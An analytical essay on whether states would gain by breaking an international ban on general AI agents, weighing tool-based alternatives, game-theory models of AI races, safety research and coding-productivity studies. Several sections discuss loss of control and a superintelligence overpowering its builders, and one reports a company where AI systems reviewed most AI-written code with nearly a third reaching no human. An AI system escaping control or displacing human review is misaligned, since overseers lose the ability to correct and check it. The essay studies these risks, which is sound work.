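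Alexander doubted even the claim about value. He imagined a tool that had studied every past attempt to make paperclips and could suggest plans that made a factory 10% more efficient, but could not go far beyond what people had already tried. A general agent might think of something entirely new. He wrote that if the tool is less effective, there will be pressure to build the agent eventually, and he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

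Alexander and Drexler seem to differ over how well services can handle unfamiliar problems. Alexander's example was planning a defence against nuclear attack, where there are few past cases to learn from and people rely on common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler treats broad reasoning as one more service, which might need a new kind of AI but need not be an agent. Language models have since shown much of that breadth while only answering questions, which supports Drexler's view.

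### Medicine, science and security

Aguirre makes a more practical case in *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of his essay. He argues that if people closed off general AI, "we may lose surprisingly little" of the benefits of AI. Today's systems are already powerful, and he thinks people have barely begun to use them. Many of the best systems are also narrow, including those that recognise speech and make scientific predictions. Developers could combine such systems with ordinary software into larger systems that are general and capable overall, while people monitor the parts and keep control.

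He thinks AI should advance science by helping scientists. Nuclear physics does not need an AI nuclear physicist, he writes, because the world already has nuclear physicists, and a medical researcher with a powerful tool will get further than one without. He wants AI that helps millions of talented people do more, rather than a server farm holding a million digital geniuses.

Drexler describes a similar route for medicine in more detail. People would use separate systems to develop techniques, model cells, analyse experiments, compare research proposals and help allocate money, rather than give a single agent the goal of curing cancer. Patients, doctors and regulators would keep their roles, as the law usually requires. He expects AI to help them too, for example by describing what a proposal would do to people. The law also limits what a general agent could add, because an agent that skipped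 clinical trials would break medical law as well as the AI ban, and one that waited for them would lose much of its speed advantage.

Aguirre concedes that immortality and the cure to all diseases will take longer without general AI, and he calls this "a real cost". He replies that cures would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society, and that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later if people waited until general AI was safe. That is a good argument about what humanity should do, but it has less force for a government with an ageing population or a company with a drug to sell, because they would bear the delay themselves and share the danger with everyone else.

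Medicine is probably not a state's strongest motive to break out of the ban, though. Once a cure is on sale, it also helps patients in rival countries, so it gives its discoverer income and prestige but little lasting power over those countries.

Aguirre suggests that the United States could seek security through an Apollo-style programme instead of a "Manhattan Project" for general AI. The programme would build security features into chips, rewrite existing software so that engineers can prove it secure, and develop proofs that an AI system has properties such as a working off-switch. It would also fund science that uses AI. Secure software would directly shrink the military value gap, because a hostile agent would find fewer weaknesses to exploit. But the gap would shrink only as fast as governments replaced old software, which is slow.

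The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of advanced technology, imagined such a world in a 2025 scenario called the Tool AI Pathway. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers based it on interviews with experts, including the economist Anton Korinek and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone. In the scenario, developers scale up powerful but controllable systems with limited agency, and people gain many of the benefits usually associated with general AI. Petrini and Erkers also describe the conditions that would make this possible and the trade-offs involved.

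The scenario runs to 2035, and Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes it as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction or an endorsement. Aguirre was one of the people Foresight interviewed, so the scenario isn't independent support for his view. But Foresight arranged for Metaculus, a forecasting site Aguirre helped found, to publish questions about the scenario's milestones, so readers can compare it with events as 2035 approaches.

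### Growth that existing systems have not yet produced

Semafor's journalist, reporting on Plan A, gave his own opinion that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately, given more data centres and other infrastructure. He gave no estimate, and the claim was not a finding of the plan. He also read Plan A as a scenario of unprecedented economic growth. Kokotajlo told him, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

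If he is right, the legal economy could keep improving for years without any new models. A state would have a profitable legal use for its chips and engineers, and more to lose from sanctions, even if the value gap did not shrink. But the new data centres could run general agents as well as tools. If companies have been slow to use today's AI, the reason matters a great deal.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a possible reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Both transformed the world, but slowly. Narayanan's slides of the same title, prepared for the World Bank, divide the process into stages: a new method appears, companies turn it into products, some people adopt them, and eventually people and organisations adapt to them. For current AI, the method is the language model, one product is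 an AI code editor, and the early adopters include people who use it to write simple apps. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and useful products, which tests of the models do not measure.

On this account, a state that secretly built a general agent would have completed only the first stage. It would still have to turn the agent into products and persuade businesses to reorganise around them, which it could hardly do in secret. Meanwhile, the permitted tools would be moving through the later stages, and the legal economy would be growing more valuable.

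Aguirre, by contrast, claims that agents could replace workers one for one. If so, they would avoid most of the slow stages of adoption, and the slow adoption of tools would become a reason to want an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that a hospital or a bank would need years of trials before it trusted an agent in that role. Each view could be right for some jobs. An agent's advantage over tools would be greatest in jobs where mistakes do little harm and the work is delivered by computer.

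### People with tools against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing a person with a machine. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always used tools to increase theirs. They therefore see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". On this view, the agent should be compared with government officials who keep to the ban and use the best permitted AI.

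They predict that autonomous AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect this especially when the trained people work in teams and have simple tools. Political events depend partly on chance, and people resist being talked into harming themselves, so beyond a certain point more intelligence helps very little. If most important tasks are like these, the value gap will stay small however capable the agent is.

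*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on LessWrong in 2026, disputes both predictions. Its author suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people, the author included, want it to be true. Experiments that compare people using AI with AI working alone are relevant to the disagreement, but they mostly measure the quality of the work. Even when the quality is equal, a general agent would save the person's salary and time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies better to decisions that a government makes a few times a year than to work that a company does a million times a day.

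### Private profit and faster decisions

A commenter on Drexler's 2023 update accepted that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but thought this left out the individual who simply wants more money. Such a person would pay a lot for an agent that could earn money in any way it found, with little or no supervision.

An owner's profit can be larger than the benefit to the economy, because some of it is money that other people lose. A ban might even increase the profit of a company that breaks it, because no rival would have a similar money-making agent. If everyone had one, competition would remove most of the profit. Better permitted tools would help the company's competitors and reduce its advantage, but not eliminate it, since the competitors would still have to pay people to choose opportunities and supervise the work. An agent that earns money would also be hard to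 hide, because it needs customers, contracts and bank accounts.

Another objection is that in a conflict, separate services with people making the decisions would take longer than a single agent to observe events, decide and act. The same commenter argued that the agent would also respond more coherently across several fronts, and that people might need friendly agents to defend them against hostile ones. Someone else in the discussion argued that if a rival gains an edge by automating slightly more of its military, each side has to match the other until both have automated everything.

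Drexler considered this problem in 2019. He agrees that machines should control actions that depend on speed, such as launching defensive missiles, but thinks that leaders can keep the strategic decisions. An AI that makes excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can glance down the list and pick one. Leaders can also approve fast responses in advance. American planners revise nuclear strategy over years and decades, but the strategy allows an overwhelming counterattack at short notice.

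This works as long as leaders can foresee the kinds of emergency they will face. Drexler expects surprises that require changing strategy at superhuman speed to be rare, particularly for governments with excellent advice. An opponent with a general agent would try to make such surprises common. However, much of the need for speed comes from missiles and drones, and Aguirre's test would allow narrow autonomous weapons.

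Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, offers a more modest defence of specialised tools. In a 2023 reply to questions about Gwern's essay, he separated intelligence from agency. He argued that an AI system gets nearly all its intelligence from learning to predict a huge, fixed dataset, because it could not take trillions of training steps if each one required it to act and wait for a result. By his account, 99.9% of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5 went into this predictor, which he called an "intelligence forklift". A light adapter then turned it into a useful product, and a similar adapter could turn it into a trading agent.

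That figure describes the models of 2023. Developers have since put much more computation into learning by trial and error, so the predictor's share is probably lower now. Barak never claimed that tools alone could provide the same economic benefits as agents, and he expected people to use AI that drives cars and executes trades. His argument implies that a ban on agents could preserve most of AI's intelligence but would lose the value of letting it act.

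### Services that a ban would forbid

Drexler sees "no compelling value" in a general agent compared with everything his services can do, but a ban on agents might forbid many of those services. Some of them are agents with bounded tasks. The development service builds new AI with little human help. Another service coordinates the others and presents them to the user as a single system, which behaves much as people would expect a well-controlled general agent to. In 2023 he wrote that the services people deal with directly would evolve into "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents".

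Suppose somebody asks such a system to open a chain of shops in another country. It plans the project, runs specialised programs, builds any that are missing, and reports back when the shops are open. That makes it a general agent, whether it runs as one program or a thousand. Drexler himself sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

How much of Drexler's model survives depends on the ban. Aguirre would allow a combined system if people make the important decisions and any independence comes with a guarantee. The guarantee must include a figure for the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof. Engineers can produce such proofs today only for fairly short programs and simple properties, so many of Drexler's services would have to wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limits on research into training methods would stop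 the development service from doing some of its most useful work. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow a superhuman translator, but a collection of services that outperformed people at every cognitive task might count as superintelligence. Plan A is the most permissive, because developers could build many services before the pause in 2035.

Aguirre also says that tools are probably manageable as long as they stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, when he wrote. His assurance does not cover the tools in Drexler's argument, which are far more powerful and good enough to make general agents pointless.

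What a state gains by breaking the ban therefore depends partly on how strict the ban is. If bounded agents and automated research are legal, Drexler may be right that a general agent adds little. If they are illegal, a state that breaks the ban also gains the value of every forbidden service. It might have no interest in a general agent and break the ban just to run the trading systems, automated laboratories and software teams that Drexler expected everyone to have.

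## The view that whoever breaks out loses too

Drexler and Aguirre try to make general agents less attractive by offering good substitutes. Other writers think a general agent would not be worth having even without substitutes, because nobody knows how to control one. A government that built an agent and lost control of it could not use it against anybody, and might fare no better than its rivals. In the formula for the net gain, this argument depends mostly on r, the chance of losing control, and L, the cost of losing it.

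### A game between two states

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually say that each state does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply that this is true only if states think losing control would do fairly little harm. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

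In their game two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of what it has built, both states get −C. C can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can matter more to a state than victory.

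A state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused. The 15% comes from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Racing also raises a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes. If σ is 0.1 and two states are evenly matched, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

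If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × p − 1

Here s is the chance that a winner who raced keeps control (0.85), and p is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6, so the condition holds if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Anyone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everybody would probably put that ratio far higher.

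A state whose rival is already racing needs a stronger reason to pause, because it will probably lose. For the same two states, C has to reach about 8.9. The paper's formulas give these ranges of C for each outcome, with the names that Roussel and colleagues use:

| | Both race (Preemption) | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Only the frontrunner pauses (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
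| Evenly matched states | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| Frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both choose alike | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

In the Trust range, both states would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. A clear lead removes that problem when C is high, because the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. When C is moderate, a lead creates another problem, because the laggard sees overtaking a frontrunner that has slowed down as its only chance.

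Pausing is easier when winning matters less or when nobody is sure how to win. For evenly matched states, the threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8 if either W is 0.7 or σ is 0.2.

The pause in this game differs from a lasting ban because one of the states still goes on to build superintelligence, safely and with the same odds as before, whereas under a ban neither does. At W = 1, the frontrunner in the table's second row values a mutual pause at 0.88, so it might welcome the pause and still dislike a ban. The laggard values the pause at only 0.12 and would probably prefer the ban. Each state also chooses only once, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation, whereas a ban has to survive years of repeated decisions.

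### Whether governments are becoming more afraid

Governments act on the C they perceive, so Roussel and colleagues look for signs that this perception is changing. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Of Americans polled that year, 61% said AI posed risks to humanity. President Biden then ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park in England, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

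Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows concern about AI more than a judgment that losing control would be worse than losing to a rival. The trend in Washington has since reversed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. (Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors.) They add that most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety, were dismissed in early 2025.

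The fear does seem to have grown among researchers and executives. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies backed him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to make such a slowdown possible. These people can raise officials' estimates of C, but they do not decide whether a state breaks a treaty.

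### A bigger prize is harder to control

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument a belief held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, superintelligence is also more dangerous to its owner. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it. For one country to get so far ahead, AI would have to improve extremely quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on a much stronger one.

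If Katzke and Futerman are right, G, r and L rise together. A leader who believes that the winner takes everything should not put a huge G into the formula and keep the r and L of an ordinary software project. The net gain could still be positive, since a large enough G could outweigh the added risk, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument also fits superintelligence better than a general agent that merely matches human experts. They think a state would benefit from such an agent mostly by spreading it through its economy, which would not bring a decisive advantage and perhaps not the matching danger either.

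A democracy that built a superintelligence first might gain little from it, even if the system obeyed its owners. The few people in charge of it would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. That ought to worry a legislature, but it would probably worry a president less if he expected to be one of the people in charge.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing even if the other holds back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to list the second player's payoff first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine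 chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be quite unreliable and still work.

The result depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, holding back would still be best against a rival certain to do the same, but a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would too. A payoff above 10 would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the payoff is 2 or 12 depends on how likely a lone builder is to keep control, a question on which Katzke and Futerman take no position.

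### Why a state might go ahead anyway

Leaders may not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to treat superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Other leaders may believe in the danger but accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communism.

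The first atomic bomb is a partial precedent. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, another physicist, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. Teller's calculations turned out to be flawed, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of races to deploy risky technologies, recounts that his colleagues were still worried when they held the first test in 1945. They had built the bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get one.

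A government may also accept that the danger is real but think its own scientists are more careful than others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead would let it stop to work on safety when necessary. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would use its lead that way. Even governments that mean to be careful will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them decides the outcome. If ten governments or companies could build a general agent, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 65%.

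Suspicion of a rival can be enough to make a state go ahead despite the risks. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because holding back seems riskier.

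The net-gain formula gives a similar result. Take an actor with an even chance of finishing (q = 0.5), a value gap G of 100, a penalty P of 40, a loss L of 200 and a 30% chance of losing control. Finishing is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 on average, and the net gain from breaking out is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so the actor should stay in the ban. But if it sees a 10% chance that a rival will break out first, and counts that as a loss of 200 too, staying in is worth −20. Breaking out, at −15, is then the better choice, provided the actor's own attempt would remove the danger from the rival.

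Suspicion that a rival is racing could help start a race even if it is wrong. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and think that American talk of a race could push it into one. People also seem to take more risks once they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they trailed, and adjusted their choices to what their opponent had done. They had much less at stake than a government would, so the experiment is only mild evidence about how governments would behave.

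### Safer agents bring the temptation back

If loss of control is the main thing that deters a state, research that makes agents easier to control weakens the deterrent. Suppose safety research permitted under the ban cuts r, the probability of losing control, from 0.3 to 0.1 and nothing else changes. Finishing is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and the net gain rises from −15 to +15, crossing zero at r = 0.2. To bring the net gain back to zero at r = 0.1, better tools would have to shrink the value gap from 100 to about 67.

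An actor that gives more weight to catastrophe holds out longer. With L at 10,000 instead of 200, the actor keeps to the ban until r falls below about 0.6%. Safety research may eventually bring r that low. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal pace cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan chose that figure to illustrate a scenario, but at that rate an r of 30% would fall to about 12% after one year and to about 0.2% after the five years that Plan A's pause would last.

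Safer technology can therefore raise the total danger for a while. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, because people take more risks when each risk gets smaller. At r = 0.3 the actor in the example never tries, so it causes no catastrophe. At r = 0.1 it tries, finishes half the time and loses control in a tenth of those cases, for a total risk of 5%. If research lowers r to 0.02, the total risk falls to 1%. Past a certain point, more safety research always helps. In Stafford and colleagues' model, bitter enemies reach that point sooner than moderate rivals, who won't gamble until the technology is safer.

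The research may also only appear to succeed. Rendall and colleagues think states have become complacent about nuclear weapons because deterrence has worked so far, and they worry that governments and companies would do the same with AI. An actor that believes r is 0.1 when it is still 0.3 expects a gain of 15 and breaks out, although the true value of doing so is −15.

### Whether safety research also rewards staying in

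The argument so far keeps the value of staying in the ban fixed, but Fudenberg and Koh let it grow. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Firms can therefore keep improving their products at the speed of safety research without risking a disaster.

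Suppose profits grow 10% a year when both firms race. If safety advances at half of racing speed, careful firms still get 5% growth, so racing adds only 5 points. Both firms then prefer restraint if racing carries a steady chance of disaster above 5% a year. If safety advances at 90% of racing speed, racing adds 1 point, and a risk above 1% is enough. These are minimum conditions, because each firm must also be unwilling to race ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress generally favours restraint, though racing remains a stable outcome if the danger is low enough. They model firms, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

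This conflicts with the earlier calculation because the ceiling rises in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where better safety knowledge lets everyone use better AI. Under a ban with a fixed ceiling, the same knowledge may have no legal use in general agents, and it helps mainly someone who breaks the ban. If a rising ceiling were worth more than 15 to the actor in the example, and the actor would lose it by cheating, the temptation at r = 0.1 would disappear. Progress on safety would also help meet the ban's conditions for being lifted sooner, and a cheater would then gain only a head start.

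Much also depends on who has the knowledge. If one country keeps it secret, that country's r falls while its rival's stays high. The first country is then more tempted to break out, and its rival has more reason to fear that it will. Rendall and colleagues favour joint research, partly because whoever builds superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. They think such collaboration might succeed even if limits on AI fail.

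Sharing knowledge reassures a state that fears a reckless rival, because a breach is less likely to kill everyone. It does little for a state that mainly fears domination. Such a state doesn't want its rival to have an agent the rival can control, and shared knowledge makes that outcome more likely. In the Katzke and Futerman example, where Chinese dominance and loss of control are equally bad, sharing gives the United States no protection against China and lowers the 10% risk that comes with going first.

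So the knowledge probably has to come with something that a cheater would lose. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer. But when technological dominance is worth a lot, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

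The parties also need to see what the others' laboratories are doing. Gan finds that matched safety research makes an agreement last longer, in one example until month 25.5 of a pause instead of month 18.9, but only if each side can verify the other's research. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. Inspectors would have to tell safety research from work on capabilities, and some research is both. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

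Scher and colleagues think verification is feasible partly because few people can do this research, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands", so a treaty could keep track of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also lists this scarcity as a factor that affects verification, along with the likelihood that AI will automate the research. If AI does, a state could run a hidden programme with few of the people inspectors were watching.

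## Does human work hold the tools back?

Writers who expect the value gap to grow and writers who expect it to shrink disagree mainly about how much of a job people must still do once the tools are good. That amount varies by job, and so does the gain from replacing the tools with a general agent.

### How much faster an agent would finish

Take a job that lasts one unit of time with today's tools. Let p be the share of that time that goes on physical processes which software cannot hurry, such as waiting for concrete to set or for patients to respond to a drug. Let h be the share in which a person gives instructions, checks results or decides. The machine does the rest, 1 − p − h, and better tools do it s times as fast. With better tools, the job takes

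p + h + (1 − p − h)/s

A general agent would do the person's share s times as fast too, so the job would take

p + (1 − p)/s

Dividing the time with tools by the time with an agent gives the agent's speed advantage. Here it is for three imaginary jobs:

| Job | Shares | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' emails, with a person reading every reply | p = 0, h = 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |
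| Developing a product that needs physical tests | p = 0.3, h = 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| Translating documents, with a person checking less as the tool improves | p = 0, h = 0.5/s | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.495 | 1.5 |

In the email example, a tool 100 times as fast writes its reply almost instantly, but the person still needs half of the original time to read it. Each improvement speeds up the agent but barely helps the person, so the agent's advantage keeps growing.

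In product development, physical tests take 30% of the original time whoever runs the project. Even an infinitely fast agent would therefore need 30% of the original time, while a project using tools would need 50%.

In translation, the time a person spends checking falls as fast as the time the machine spends working. Suppose a job used to take 100 hours and the person did half of it. Once the tools are 100 times as fast, the person spends half an hour and the tools about an hour, while an agent would do the whole job in an hour. The agent would then be about 1.5 times as fast. If the person had started with more than half of the work, that ratio would be somewhat higher, but always below 2.

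The person's part has to shrink quickly for this to happen. If it only halves each time the tools become four times as fast, an agent is about 6 times as fast at s = 100, and its advantage keeps growing.

In the formula, the steps happen one after another, but a person can start a second job while the machine works on the first. Output is then limited by how many jobs each person can look after. Someone who needs half a unit of time per email can handle two emails per unit, so little changes there. But a manager who spends 0.2 units on each product could run five projects at once while the tests go on, and agents could run as many as the laboratories had room for. The limit of 1.67 applies to how soon one product is ready, and an agent's advantage in the number of products could be larger.

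### What the extra speed is worth

The time an agent saves on each job is the difference between the two times, h(1 − 1/s). For the emails, that is 0.25 units at s = 2 and 0.495 at s = 100. The agent's speed advantage, which is the ratio of the two times, rises from 1.5 to 50.5 over that range, but the time saved only about doubles. It can never exceed the 0.5 units that the person's half takes.

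A company that answers a fixed number of emails would therefore save at most the wages for that half, like the hospital with a fixed number of scans. Even where customers want more, the price of most things falls when supply grows a lot, so the value of an agent's output would usually grow more slowly than the output itself.

### Bottleneck and accessory work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), a theoretical draft by a Yale economist, divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and accessory. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when the amount or the price of that work also rises without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science, making decisions and defending the country. Work is accessory if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. For this group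 he suggests the arts, hospitality, perhaps the courts, and the work of academic economists.

In Restrepo's model, either people or computers can do each kind of work, and matching an hour of a person's work takes a certain amount of compute. He assumes that general AI makes this amount finite for all work, including physical work that computers do by controlling machines, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He proves that computers then take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some accessory work may stay entirely human. If computers did only half of the bottleneck work, the economy would wastefully produce ever more of that half beside a fixed amount of the other.

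Output in the long run is roughly

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace the human work, and A is the output per unit of compute. Before general AI, people and computers typically multiply each other's output, so a shortage of people limits what the computers can produce. After general AI, their contributions add together instead, and the economy grows as fast as its compute.

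Restrepo does not discuss a ban, but a ban would reserve some work for people, and he lists decision-making as a likely bottleneck. Suppose output under the ban is the square root of compute times labour, a common textbook form. If compute grows a hundredfold and the population stays the same, output grows tenfold. In Restrepo's end state, where people contribute very little, output would grow nearly a hundredfold. The economy with agents would therefore pull further and further ahead, even though compute grew equally fast in both. If the reserved work turned out to be accessory rather than a bottleneck, the economy under the ban could grow just as fast.

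The end state is also a long way off. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, using an estimate from early 2023, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If software needed as much compute as a brain, the computers of 2023 could have done the work of 1,000 to 100,000 people. Capacity has grown a great deal since, but replacing billions of workers would take far more. A state that broke the ban would start with a small artificial workforce, and most of the gain would come later, as it does for the agents' economy in most runs of the RAND model.

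Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher with general AI than without it, although they would stop growing. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without general AI and earn what they earned before. By the same reasoning, a country that kept to a ban would not become poorer merely because another country broke it, unless the two competed for something scarce, such as energy. It would fall behind the other country, but that probably matters more for its defence than for its households.

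### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

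The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The next tools edit code while the developer watches, and the latest work alone on a task and hand back the result. Adopting all of them multiplied a developer's output as follows:

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
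| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 times |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues think human work accounts for most of the difference, because someone still has to review the code, fit it into the project and decide when to publish.

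They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, plenty of code can hardly make up for a lack of reviewers, though it could if the elasticity were above 1. If reviewing effort stays the same and 1% more code yields 0.5% more finished changes, their formula implies that an unlimited supply of code would yield only 26% more finished changes. Real developers can move some of their time from writing to reviewing, so the true limit is probably higher.

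These results resemble the email example, where a person reads every reply. An agent that also reviewed and released the software would escape the limit. But a tool that helps with a late stage does more good than an equally powerful tool for an early one, because less of its gain is lost before the software reaches the customer. If developers of permitted tools concentrate on reviewing and testing, the value gap could narrow quickly without anyone breaking a ban.

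Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and barely in others, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or customers take time to find them, and the data don't settle which. An agent that wrote and released apps entirely by itself would still need the same customers to find and use them.

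The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may not remove every difference between those who adopted them and those who did not. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where a manager can order people to adopt the tools.

### A company that automated its reviews

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one company that tried to remove the limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in accepted pull requests. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

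The company got there in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate that AI itself multiplied the number by 1.46, which leaves out changes that affected everyone in the same month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

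The company's pull requests rose 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, but the company made up most of the shortfall with automated reviews. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month, and approved roughly twice as many pull requests as before without commenting. As a result, the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

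So the person's part of a job can shrink under pressure, as in the translation example, but here it shrank more slowly than output grew. The share of pull requests that got a written comment roughly halved while the number of pull requests tripled, which puts this company somewhere between the translators and the people reading emails.

Code quality does not seem to have collapsed. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a quick repair. These measures would not detect slower damage, such as a growing body of code that nobody at the company understands.

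Similar habits exist outside companies. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

This makes the translation example less reassuring for a ban. The person's part can shrink because checking has become easier, which lets people keep control with less work. But at this company it shrank partly because many more changes went through without a human check. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, other AI systems reviewed most of them, and nearly a third reached no human reviewer. The value gap was smaller because the tools worked more like agents. A strict ban might forbid this arrangement, which would bring back the bottleneck.

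### Does the person still add anything?

The speed formula assumes that an agent would do the person's part just as well. If people improve the result, removing them lowers its quality, but if they make it worse, using an agent instead improves quality as well as speed.

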